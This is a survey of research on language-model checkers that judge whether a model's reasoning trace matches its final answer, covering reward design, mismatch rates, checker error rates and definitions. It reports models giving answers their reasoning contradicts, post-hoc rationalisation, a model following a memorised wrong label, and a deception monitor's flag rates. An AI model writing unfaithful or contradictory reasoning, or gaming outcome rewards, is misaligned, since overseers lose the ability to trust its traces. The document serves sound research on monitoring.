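# How Reliable Are Language-Model Checkers of Consistency Between Reasoning and Answer?

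## Why anyone checks whether reasoning matches the answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Users read this reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, to learn why the model answered as it did, and developers read it to find errors and misconduct that the answer alone would not show. Both assume that the answer follows from the trace, which is not always true. Since nobody can read millions of traces, researchers now often use a second model, here called a checker, to judge whether a trace and its final answer match.

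*CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models for law and medicine, includes an example from a Chinese legal exam in which a model's reasoning contradicts its answer. A company borrows a set of equipment, damages it and agrees to buy it. The seller keeps ownership until the company pays, but a fire destroys the equipment before then. The answer key marks two options as correct, A (the buyer bears the risk of loss) and C (the buyer still owes the price). The model called A and D correct and B incorrect. It also called C incorrect, on the grounds that the burnt equipment had no value left and the buyer owed nothing. Yet the last line of its reasoning names A and C, as does its final answer. The response scores full marks, but a reader who wants to know whether the buyer must pay will find that the model's analysis of C contradicts its final answer.

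Researchers can run a checker on thousands of responses and use the share it flags to compare models or follow one model through training. OpenAI compared models this way in its 2025 system card for GPT-5, the safety document that accompanied the model. It ran a monitor on reasoning traces from conversations representative of real use to detect deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 model and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On a single response, a checker can warn the user or hold the answer back until a person has looked at it. Developers can also use the checker's verdict as a reward in training. Lin and colleagues, for example, subtract a point from the model's reward when the checker cannot match the trace to the answer.

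### What an outcome reward grades

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model, called the policy, writes a response, a program scores it, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. For questions with a known answer, the usual score is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not, often with a small extra reward for correct formatting. Checking a multiple-choice answer against a key takes no expertise, while grading a legal or medical argument takes an expert or a large, expensive model.

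Nearly all the training studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the policy writes a group of responses, typically six or eight in these studies, and GRPO scores each one against the rest of its group. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, then receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

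where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This score is the response's advantage. Suppose that two of eight responses are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then makes the whole text of the right responses more likely and the whole text of the wrong ones less likely, within limits that keep each step small. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the policy nothing.

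This calculation doesn't use the trace. *Agon* (2026), a paper on training two models in competition, points out that two responses with the same answer receive the same advantage however they reasoned. Both of the right responses above get +1.73 even if one derives its answer and the other argues for a different option. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the trace derives X = −11, but the final answer is 10 and the response still earns the full reward.

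However, training does change the trace, because the update applies to the whole response. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways this can go wrong. When bad reasoning precedes the right answer letter, the positive advantage reinforces the shortcut that produced the letter. When sound reasoning precedes the wrong letter, the negative advantage makes that reasoning less likely, which they argue pushes the policy towards shorter, more hedged traces.

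Training's effect on a model's answer is especially easy to see when the answer key is wrong. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem whose correct answer is 24 but whose training label rewarded 48. The model repeatedly worked out 24 in its reasoning and then gave 48. Anthropic traced the wrong answer to an internal feature promoting "48" that was already active while the model processed the problem statement, which suggests that the model had memorised the label. Anthropic often saw this kind of wavering on mislabelled training problems, but did not see wavering with apparent distress in ordinary pilot use.

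An outcome reward also reinforces traces that contain almost no reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a representative trace for a futoshiki puzzle (a number grid with inequality signs) is one sentence stating that the player needs to solve the puzzle. Replacing GRPO with a variant called DrGRPO left the traces about as uninformative. Long traces don't guarantee informative reasoning either. *Agon* notes that on hard problems a policy can raise its expected reward most easily by fitting more attempts into one trace. In its own GRPO runs, the average trace grew from 6,100 to 8,100 tokens (word fragments) while accuracy rose by 7 percentage points.

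### How often trace and answer disagree

When Lin and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO on JEC-QA, a collection of Chinese judicial exam questions, the share of inconsistent responses rose from 7% to 31%. In their main results, the same kind of training doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 29.3% to 58.5%. On held-out questions, the trace did not match the answer for 285 of the trained model's 1,236 right answers (23%) and 365 of its 878 wrong answers (42%). Lin and colleagues read the higher rate among wrong answers as a sign of hesitation on hard questions. The share of responses that were both right and consistent still rose, from 28.5% to 45.0%. On US medical exam questions, consistency fell less, from 88.7% to 81.3%.

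Most of the other measurements come from models that answer questions about images or video. Huang and colleagues took a model that had already learned from written-out reasoning and trained it with GRPO. Consistency fell from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a benchmark of expert-level questions about videos, and from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, which tests mathematics with images. Human experts who judged 50 responses from each benchmark also found drops, from 86% to 82% on MMVU and from 88% to 82% on MathVista, but these differences amount to only two and three responses.

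Jia and colleagues found a steeper change over a longer stretch of training. Averaged over five benchmarks, inconsistency rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. They also report a stricter accuracy that doesn't count right answers with inconsistent traces. Training raised ordinary accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but stricter accuracy only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Unlike on the legal questions, almost all of the gain came from answers that the trace did not support. A 7-billion-parameter model started with fewer such answers than a 3-billion-parameter one, but their share grew in both.

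*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, with about 719,000 responses from four vision-language models at early, middle and late stages of training. Mismatch persisted throughout training and often became more common. It was rarer on visual perception questions, where the model can often read the answer off the image, than on mathematics and puzzles. After standard training, the rates ranged from 8% for the strongest model on a perception benchmark to 100% for the weakest on PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles. The weakest model still answered 51% of those puzzles correctly.

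Cao and colleagues found that when the trace and the final answer disagreed, the final answer was right more often than the answer the trace implied. This would be expected if training improves the answer in a way that doesn't depend on the written reasoning. Huang and colleagues report nearly the opposite for Video-R1-7B, another GRPO-trained model. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer, and only 2.5% combined wrong reasoning with a right one. The two studies used different models, tasks and judges, so there is no general rule yet for whether to believe the reasoning or the answer when they disagree.

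All of these rates measure whether a trace agrees with its answer, but a trace can agree with its answer and still be bad reasoning. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) compares traces that reached the same correct answer to the same problem. It found spurious reasoning in 35% of the traces that agreed least with the model's other attempts and in 22% of those that agreed most.

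### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

A checker produced every mismatch rate above except those for the two samples of 50 that people judged. Lin and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and Cao and colleagues used GPT-5. The figures therefore depend on how accurate those checkers are and on the rules for counting their verdicts. For one model on the MathVision benchmark, Cao and colleagues report an inconsistency rate of 15.8% in their main results, but their breakdown of the same benchmark by correctness puts 60.7% of responses in the inconsistent groups. The most likely explanation is that the two counts treat traces with no extractable conclusion differently.

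A checker can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a real mismatch that it passes as consistent, and a false alarm is a consistent pair that it flags. Cao and colleagues also trained a small checker of their own to supply rewards, and tested it on 10,014 responses to mathematics questions, taking GPT-5's verdicts as the truth. Their published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
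|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 3,750 | 1,200 (misses) | 4,950 |
| Consistent pair | 700 (false alarms) | 4,350 | 5,050 |

The checker caught 76% of the mismatches (its recall) and wrongly flagged about 14% of the consistent pairs. Of the pairs it flagged, 84% were real mismatches (its precision).

Precision depends heavily on how common mismatches are, and in this test they made up half the cases. If the true rate were 7%, the level Lin and colleagues report before training, a checker with the same error rates would flag about 182 of every 1,000 responses, and only 53 of those flags would be correct. The measured rate would be 18% instead of 7%. If the true rate then rose to 31%, the measured rate would rise to 33%. Steady error rates like these make a rise look smaller than it is and cannot produce one when the true rate is flat, so the upward trends are better evidence than the exact levels.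 But the error rates may not stay steady, because training changes the text that the checker reads. If traces become terser or stranger, false alarms could increase even if the true mismatch rate stayed the same.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's monitor, which had 81% precision and 84% recall on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. If deception is rarer in real use than in that set, a larger share of real-use flags will be false. The monitor flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would account for nearly half of those flags.

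Many checkers return a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the threshold above which a response counts as a mismatch. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. To compare checkers without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen mismatch higher than a randomly chosen consistent response, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common mismatches are, because it always compares one mismatch with one consistent response. A checker with a high AUROC can therefore produce mostly false alarms when mismatches are rare.

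## What counts as a mismatch

A checker's miss and false-alarm rates depend on which pairs of trace and answer count as mismatches. Researchers use "mismatch" for three different relations, and a checker that detects one of them well can fail to detect another.

### Contradiction, non-support and unfaithful reasoning

A trace contradicts its answer when the trace's conclusion and the answer cannot both be true. Cao and colleagues give an example from a visual perception benchmark, where a model had to decide whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. In its trace, the model concludes that the trailer is closer, but its answer is the traffic cone, which is correct.

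*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how multimodal models behave in their responses, counts two statements as a contradiction only if they concern the same quantity under the same conditions, they cannot both be true, and the response has not withdrawn either one. A response that derives x = 3, confirms it by substitution and then answers x = 5 meets these conditions. If the response instead finds a mistake after deriving 3 and works its way to 5, it has withdrawn the first value, so there is no contradiction.

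Non-support means that the trace gives no real grounds for the answer, even if it doesn't conflict with the answer. The one-sentence futoshiki trace that only restates the task is a clear example. *Beg to Differ* (2025), a study of mismatches across languages, describes a less obvious example, in which a trace calls a product the best choice because of its "superior features" but offers no evidence for them.

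*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) generates possible reasoning traces behind students' wrong answers in mathematics. To test whether a trace supports the student's answer, it hides the answer, has a model continue from the trace, and counts how often the model arrives at that answer. The model is instructed to follow the student's logic without correcting it, and the paper separately counts the cases where it corrects the mistake anyway. A trace passes if it contains enough to reconstruct the answer, whether or not the answer is right.

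The support a checker finds also depends on how much of the trace it is given. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) looked for mismatches in transcripts of AI safety evaluations. The highest mismatch rate, 26%, came from Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about the stages of a model's training. But Santano received only a summary of that model's reasoning, which may have left out some of the grounds for its answers.

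Reasoning is unfaithful when the trace did not produce the answer. Unlike contradiction and non-support, this is a claim about cause, so the text may show no mismatch. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and said no. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again said no. In 200 runs of each question, it said no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each trace matches its answer, so a checker that reads one response at a time would find no mismatch. Read together, the traces suggest that a leaning towards "no" shaped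 the answers and the arguments came after.

A trace can also be incomplete without giving a false cause. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour by experiment, found traces that omit important parts of a decision. Even if every statement in such a trace is true, a reader could not predict from it what the model did.

### Contradictions on multiple-choice questions

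Lin and colleagues divide contradictions on multiple-choice questions into three types. In over-exclusion, the model rejects every option in its trace but picks one as its answer. In over-selection, it endorses several options in the trace, say A, B and D, but gives only some of them, say A and B, as its answer. In a dissociated answer, it endorses one option in the trace but gives a different one as its answer. During standard training, over-selection and dissociated answers became much more common, while over-exclusion rose only slightly. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model became less likely to rule out wrong options.

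The types are harder to apply than they sound. One MathVision question shows a building made of five cubes and asks which of five other buildings cannot be made from it by moving a single cube. The trace concludes that none of the five can be made, and the answer is A. Cao and colleagues describe the trace as rejecting every option. But the question asks which building cannot be made, so the trace in effect selects all five, which is over-selection.

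### Consistent is not the same as correct

A consistency checker does not grade the answer. After standard training, the 2,114 responses that Lin and colleagues collected on held-out legal questions split as follows:

| | Trace matches answer | Trace does not match answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 951 | 285 |
| Wrong answer | 513 | 365 |

A perfect checker would pass every response in the left-hand column, though 35% of them are wrong. It would also flag 285 responses with correct answers.

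A trace can go wrong in its premises as well as in its logic. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, pushed small models towards wrong answers by altering their internal activations, and then had GPT-5-mini judge the traces that came out. It judged whether all the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them, which gives four classes:

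| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In an example of non-entailment, the question states that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall. The trace repeats this, but the model answers that it is implausible for limes to be the cheapest. In an example of confabulation, the question states that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The trace wrongly infers from this that Ada finished above Mel, and concludes that Ada came first. A consistency checker only has to compare the trace with the answer, so it should flag the first example and pass the second.

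However, the golf example could have been placed in the other column. "Ada finished above Mel" is false, but the trace presents it as following from a true statement. GPT-5-mini treated it as a false premise, and the conclusion follows from that premise. A judge that treated it as a faulty step would rule that the conclusion does not follow. Even the same judge does not always classify a trace the same way twice. When GPT-5-mini judged 200 traces a second time, it gave the same verdict on whether the conclusion followed for 89.5% of them, and the same class for 81.5%.

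Some papers use "consistency" to mean the stability of a model's answers over repeated runs. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74.3% accuracy but scored 16.3 points lower on consistency, which suggests that many of its right answers were partly luck. Stability is separate from whether a trace matches its answer. A model that works out 24 but answers 48 on every run is perfectly stable, while one whose answer changes between runs can still write a matching trace each time.

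### Draft reliance and draft-answer consistency

Many reasoning models first write a long trace and then a response to the user, which may contain more explanation before the final answer. The answer could come from the trace, the later explanation or neither. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* by changing the trace's conclusion and observing the model's answer. They added either a bare statement that a different option was correct or an argument for that option written by GPT-4o-mini.

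Let $x$ be the question, $T'$ the edited trace and $G$ the later explanation, and let $M$ be the model's final answer given these. Draft reliance is the share of cases in which the explanation makes no difference to the answer:

$$M(x, T', G) = M(x, T', \varnothing)$$

Draft-answer consistency is the share of cases in which the final answer matches the conclusion stated in the edited trace:

$$M(x, T') = \operatorname{ANS}(T')$$

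where ANS extracts that conclusion. In one example, a trace on a survey question about Tunisia ends on option B, 39%. When QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, had to answer at once, it gave B. When it could explain first, it argued that 39% did not fit the data and gave A, 24%. The two answers differ, so the case fails on reliance, and the second answer also fails on consistency.

The two measures can differ widely. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, QwQ-32B scored 83.8% on reliance and 19.5% on consistency. In most cases, the later explanation did not change the answer, but that answer was not the one the trace ended on. Xiong and colleagues interpret a pass on reliance as showing that the trace alone determines the answer. QwQ's scores count against this reading, because a model that ignored the trace and worked from the question would also answer the same way both times.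 High reliance shows only that the later explanation had little effect.

Low consistency can also be interpreted in more than one way. Xiong and colleagues point out that a trace may contain the right result partway through and end on a wrong one, in which case departing from its conclusion improves accuracy. They also inserted the conclusions themselves, so the 19.5% measures how often QwQ accepts a conclusion it didn't write. Its answers may match its own unedited traces much more often.

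### Hard cases

Some traces switch conclusions near the end. If the switch is explained, most definitions count only the final conclusion, and Santano explicitly treats hedging and exploring several directions as normal. An unexplained switch is harder to classify. The legal exam response about the burnt equipment rejects option C, then names it in the last line of the trace and in the answer. A checker that compares the answer with the last stated conclusion would pass it. Under the conditions in *Beyond Correctness* it is a contradiction, because the response never withdraws its rejection of C. Santano's rules give the same verdict, because they require checking the trace for incompatible arguments before comparing its conclusion with the answer. The stricter rule is better for a reader who relies on the analysis of C, but it is harder to apply, because the checker must work out which earlier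 claims still stand and long traces contain many false starts.

In other cases the model silently corrects an error. If a trace computes 7 × 8 = 54 and the answer is 56, the two contradict each other even though the answer is right. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, planted numerical errors in traces for arithmetic word problems and let the models continue. They call a recovery faithful when the model pointed out the error and fixed it, and unfaithful when it reached the right answer without mentioning any error. A silent correction can also happen inside the trace, so that one line in the middle is wrong but the final number is right. A checker that compares only conclusions will pass that trace, so catching the error requires a checker that follows every step. Yee and colleagues sorted the recoveries by hand because they could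 not get a language model to do it accurately.

Yee and colleagues call a trace "faithful" if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion, which is closer to support than to faithfulness in the causal sense. Two papers can therefore give the same trace opposite labels even if they agree on the facts.

A trace may also state no conclusion. Cao and colleagues label such cases "None" and count them as inconsistent, and Lin and colleagues penalise a trace if their checker finds no clear verdict on the options. Arcuschin and colleagues give these traces a separate label, "Unknown", which also covers refusals. Each rule suits some traces better than others. A trace that lists five candidates and chooses none does not support its answer, but one that establishes there are 12 boxes of 4 pencils and leaves the multiplication to the answer does support 48. A trace cut off by a length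 limit is best treated as impossible to judge.

The last hard case is a flawless derivation of an answer the model had already chosen. This can happen in practice, since Cox and colleagues could often predict a model's answer from its activations before it wrote any reasoning. Such a trace is consistent and correct, but it is unfaithful if the derivation did not affect the answer. A consistency checker that passes it has made no error, because the trace supports the answer. Readers can still use the trace to judge whether the answer is justified, but it may mislead them if they want to predict how the model will handle the next question.

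### Is consistency necessary or sufficient for faithful reasoning?

Consistency between a trace and an answer does not prove that the trace helped produce the answer, as the river example and the flawless derivation show. It can still be evidence, but how strong depends on the task. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, a trace that leads to the answer probably helped produce it. A matching trace is weak evidence if the model could have answered at once. This fits the results of Cox and colleagues, who were worst at predicting answers in advance on logic puzzles, the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

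It is less clear whether consistency is necessary. The argument for it is that a complete and accurate account of how a model reached an answer has to end at that answer, so a trace that concludes "trailer" cannot fully explain the answer "traffic cone". Santano adds that the cause of the mismatch hardly matters to someone running a safety evaluation, because they can no longer use the trace as evidence of how the model decided, whether it was confused, rationalising or acting strategically.

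The argument against requiring consistency for faithfulness is that a trace can help cause an answer without being a complete account of it. If a model takes a correct result from the middle of the trace and ignores the wrong last line, as Xiong and colleagues suggest can happen, the answer depends on a trace that it contradicts. The same is true if the model follows its reasoning to the end and then writes the wrong option letter. So consistency is necessary if a faithful trace must be a complete account, but not if it only needs to have influenced the answer.

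When Arcuschin and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient, they mean consistency across pairs of opposite questions. They acknowledge that even an inconsistent pair could be innocent, since rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, and the model could then reason honestly from different facts each time. They think this is unlikely to explain most of their cases, partly because the biases are systematic and partly because the model's activations contain some information about the bias before the reasoning starts.

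### How definitions change the measured rate

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B after standard training, Cao and colleagues report an inconsistency rate on MathVision of 15.8% in their main results and 60.7% in their breakdown by correctness. The treatment of missing conclusions probably explains the difference. The higher rate consists of 1.48% of responses that were inconsistent but right and 59.24% that were inconsistent and wrong. On PuzzleVQA, the two rates for this model nearly agree, at 16.3% and 16.5%.

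Their written definitions allow both figures. The labelling rules count a response with no extractable conclusion as inconsistent, but the formula for the rate divides by "valid" samples only, meaning those whose reasoning and answer can be extracted. Suppose that the main results leave out the responses without a conclusion and the breakdown includes them. If $n$ is their share of all responses, then

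$$0.158\,(1 - n) + n = 0.607$$

and $n$ is about 0.53. On this inference, which Cao and colleagues neither confirm nor rule out, about 53% of the responses had no extractable conclusion and only about 7% contradicted themselves.

Two details support it. First, only 2.4% of the inconsistent responses in the breakdown are right, whereas guessing would get 20% on questions with five options, like the MathVision examples in the paper. Most of these responses therefore probably had no usable answer. Second, Cao and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens when training on mathematics, and a similar cap during testing would have cut many responses short. But the model's accuracy is 13.0% in the main results and 10.6% in the breakdown, which does not fit, so the two counts may also cover different sets of responses.

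The choice of count affects what the paper's own training method appears to achieve. Adding a consistency reward roughly halved the rate by either count, from 15.8% to 8.3% by one and from 60.7% to 30.8% by the other. By the same equation, however, the share of responses without a conclusion fell from 53% to 25%, while the share that contradict themselves fell only from about 7% to 6%. If the inference is right, the reward mainly led more responses to reach a conclusion.

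Definitions matter just as much when researchers measure unfaithful reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from 12 models. In each trace, the model had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint in the prompt, and the classifiers judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases rated 74.4% of the traces faithful. The same search backed by a panel of three language models rated 82.6% faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated 69.7% faithful.

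The phrase search looks for any mention of the hint, while Young intended Sonnet to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The gap was widest for hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people, such as a remark that a professor favours some option. For these hints, the search with the panel rated 97.3% of traces faithful, while Sonnet rated 53.9% faithful. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the twelve models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the search with the panel and seventh under Sonnet.

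## How the checkers are built

Researchers build consistency checkers in four main ways, and one short response can show how they differ. Cao and colleagues give an example from a vision-language model after standard training. The model must say where a kangaroo is in a picture with a circle, a triangle and a square. In option B, the kangaroo is in the circle and the square but not the triangle. In option C, it is in the triangle and the square but not the circle. The model concludes in its reasoning trace that the kangaroo is "in the square and the triangle but not in the circle", which is option C. It then gives B as its final answer, which is correct. A good checker should flag the response because the trace contradicts the answer.

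### Extracting the conclusion and comparing it

Lin and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, as their checker and withhold the final answer from it. A program splits the response into trace and answer, then sends the checker the question, the trace and three worked examples. The prompt presents the trace as a student's reasoning and instructs the checker to identify which answer the student believes is correct. The checker returns one or more option letters, and the program compares them with the final answer. In the kangaroo example, the checker should return C. Since the final answer is B, the program then subtracts a point from the policy's reward. It also subtracts a point when the checker finds no clear judgement on the options. Lin and colleagues first train the policy to discuss the options one at a time so that the checker has something explicit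 to read.

The checker isn't shown the final answer, so the answer can't bias how it interprets the trace. The comparison is also exact, so on legal questions with several correct options, the checker catches an answer that omits an option identified as correct in the trace.

The question can still influence the checker. A model that can solve the problem may return the option it considers right instead of the one the trace endorses. Cao and colleagues, who use GPT-5 to label their benchmark responses, try to prevent this. Their prompt tells GPT-5 not to use outside knowledge to guess the correct answer, and it no longer includes the answer key that was in an earlier version.

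Lin and colleagues argue that a small model is good enough, because it only has to recognise statements such as "Option A is correct". They compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, taking DeepSeek-V3's verdicts as the truth. The 0.5-billion-parameter model detected 21% of the inconsistencies, the 1.5-billion model detected 40%, and the 7-billion model detected 94%. These detection rates don't account for false alarms, so a checker that flagged every response would score 100%. Lin and colleagues report no false-alarm rates alongside them.

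The two low figures are surprising for this design. A model that returned options at random would rarely match the final answer, so the program would flag most real mismatches. If the test used the same procedure as training, the smallest model must usually have returned the same option as the final answer, perhaps by copying the last letters in the trace. In the legal response about the burnt equipment, copying A and C from the last line would produce a match despite the earlier rejection of C.

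A larger model might return A and C as well, because the prompt asks for the student's final answer. Extraction reduces the trace to one conclusion, so it cannot detect whether an earlier step conflicts with that conclusion or whether the trace gives any grounds for it. For example, a trace containing only "the answer is B" would pass whenever the final answer was B.

Running the 7-billion-parameter checker on every response lengthened a training step from 2 minutes to about 3.5. Lin and colleagues also tried replacing the checker with regular expressions, which are patterns that a program searches for in text. These take almost no compute, but they only find conclusions worded in ways that the person who wrote the patterns anticipated.

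In Cao and colleagues' labelling procedure, GPT-5 also extracts conclusions, but it sees the trace and the answer together and makes the comparison itself. For each training response, it writes down the trace's conclusion, copies the final answer, notes whether each is among the options, and labels the pair Yes, No or None. The prompts contain many rules about which answers are equivalent. For example, an option's letter and its text count as the same answer, but "light orange" and "orange" count as different answers.

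One of these rules differs between the training and benchmark responses. Suppose a trace ends with 17, which is not among the options, and the model answers 17 anyway. On a training response, GPT-5 should copy both values and label the pair consistent. On a benchmark response, it should record that the trace has no conclusion, because a conclusion must be one of the listed options, and the pair then counts as inconsistent. A classifier trained on the training labels therefore learns a slightly different rule from the one used to produce the published benchmark rates.

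### Asking for a verdict

A simpler checker reads the trace and the answer together and outputs whether they match. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini this way to produce their consistency rates for MathVista and MMVU. In *Escape the Language Prior*, Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026) used a similar checker to train a model that answers questions about sound recordings.

The checker in the audio study is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model that stays unchanged while the policy trains. Its prompt contains the reasoning trace and the final answer but not the question or the recording. The checker must reply NO if the trace's conclusion disagrees with the final answer or if the trace visibly stops too early, and YES otherwise. Xiao and colleagues wrote the prompt so that the checker would detect contradictions and unfinished reasoning without grading the facts.

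A checker that is not given the question could miss the contradiction in the kangaroo example. The trace describes the animal's position in words, but the final answer is just the letter B. Without the list of options, the checker cannot determine what B stands for, and its instructions then favour YES. It could catch the contradiction if the policy had written out the text of option B in its answer.

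The same default passes many traces that don't support their answers. Under a literal reading of the rules, the futoshiki trace that only restates the task passes, because it reaches no conclusion that could contradict the answer and isn't visibly cut off. A NO is also ambiguous, because it covers both traces that contradict the answer and traces that stop early. Some traces that stop early may contain sound reasoning that ran into a length limit.

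A direct verdict is more flexible than extraction. It works for answers that run to a sentence or a paragraph, where a program has no letters to compare, and it lets the checker take the whole argument into account. But because the checker is given the answer along with the trace, it may interpret an ambiguous trace as leading to that answer. A one-word verdict also doesn't show which conclusion the checker found in the trace, so a person auditing it has to read the trace.

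Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's overall consistency rates with those of human experts. Across three models and two benchmarks, the experts' rates were 0.7 to 3.7 points higher. Similar overall rates are weaker evidence than a measured accuracy, because misses and false alarms can cancel out in the total even when the judges disagree about many individual responses.

The cost of a checker depends on which model it uses. Cao and colleagues tried using GPT-4o-mini to provide training rewards, but only for one policy and one training set, because calling it for every response was expensive. Xiao and colleagues avoid per-call fees by running their open model on the same server that generates the policy's responses.

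### Training an entailment classifier

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging how two texts relate. Given one text, the premise, a model decides whether it entails a second text, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. "The trailer is closer than the cone" contradicts "The cone is closer", for instance, and leaves open whether the trailer is red. Cao and colleagues turn consistency checking into a task of this kind. For a question $q$, a trace $t$ and an answer $a$, the premise $P$ and the hypothesis $H$ are

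$$P = [\text{Question: } q;\ \text{Thinking: } t], \qquad H = [\text{The final answer is: } a]$$

The pair is consistent if $P$ entails $H$. Cao and colleagues use only two labels, so a pair counts as inconsistent if $P$ contradicts $H$ or leaves it undecided.

They sampled about 90,000 of the roughly 719,000 training responses that GPT-5 labelled, by task, label and training stage, and set aside a fifth for testing. They trained ModernBERT-large, an encoder model, on the rest. It reads the premise and the hypothesis together and outputs a probability that they are consistent, instead of writing text. For the kangaroo response, this probability should be close to 0. During reinforcement learning, the policy's consistency reward is this probability multiplied by a weight, so a pair with an intermediate probability earns partial credit.

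On the held-out pairs, the classifier agreed with GPT-5 87.3% of the time. The results differed widely by task:

| Task | Test pairs | Accuracy | Mismatches caught | Consistent pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10,014 | 81.0% | 75.7% | 86.1% |
| Visual puzzles | 6,037 | 97.3% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Spatial questions | 2,036 | 89.2% | 87.4% | 91.1% |

These rates imply that mathematics produced about 85% of all misses, although it made up 55% of the test. If only 7% of responses were mismatched, about 72% of the classifier's flags on puzzles would be correct, compared with 29% on mathematics.

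Cao and colleagues do not explain why puzzles are so much easier. One likely reason is that a puzzle's answer is a single number, colour, shape or size, which the classifier can often match against a word near the end of the trace, whereas in mathematics it may have to recognise that two expressions are equal. Another likely reason is that a program generated the puzzles, so many of them probably resemble each other closely. The researchers also do not mention keeping questions separate when sampling, so responses to the same question may appear in both the training and the test data. Accuracy on new questions could therefore be lower than the table suggests, even if GPT-5's labels are right.

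ModernBERT-large has about 0.4 billion parameters, fewer than the smallest Qwen2.5 model that Lin and colleagues tested. Yet it caught most mismatches on every task, while the Qwen model caught 21%. The two studies used different tasks and reference labels, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that training on labelled examples can make up for small size. The main expense is having GPT-5 label the data. The classifier is then much cheaper to run than a large language model, though it may need new labels for a new kind of task.

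Cao and colleagues also limited the classifier's input to 2,048 tokens, which was enough for policies whose responses they had capped at 512 or 1,024. The traces in *Agon*, which averaged 6,100 tokens or more, would not fit. ModernBERT can accept up to 8,192 tokens, but many traces from reasoning models are longer. If the program cuts off the end of a long trace, the classifier's input may not include the conclusion.

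Including the question in the premise causes a different problem. A futoshiki puzzle has only one solution, so the question by itself entails the right answer. Under the written definition, a right answer would therefore be consistent even if the trace were empty. But GPT-5 labels a trace without a conclusion as inconsistent. How the classifier handles such cases depends on what it learned from these labels, so we can't predict it from the entailment formula alone. The conflict matters less for questions about images, because the classifier receives only text, and the question often does not determine the answer without the image.

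Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, use an entailment score for a narrower purpose. They train models to answer questions from retrieved documents and to refuse when the documents do not contain the answer. Sometimes a model reaches an answer in its trace but refuses anyway. In one case, the question is who has scored the most goals in world football. In the trace, the model identifies Josef Bican, with 805 goals, but its final answer is an apology for not finding anything in the search results.

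To discourage such cases, Sim and colleagues add a reward equal to an NLI model's score for how strongly the trace entails the decision to answer or refuse. The response about Bican should score low. However, the reward as they define it covers only that decision. If the trace arrived at Bican but the final answer was another player, the decision to answer would still follow from the trace. The researchers also use an NLI verdict to measure how often the trace and the final output agree after training. If the same model produces the score and the verdict, its systematic errors will affect both the reward and the measurement.

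### Checks that need the model itself

All the checkers so far work on finished text. Huang and colleagues also test consistency by running the policy a second time. They keep the trace and the image or video, shuffle the answer options, and have the policy answer again without writing new reasoning. If the trace determines the answer, the policy should choose the same option wherever it now appears in the list. The option-shuffling consistency rate is the share of questions on which this happens:

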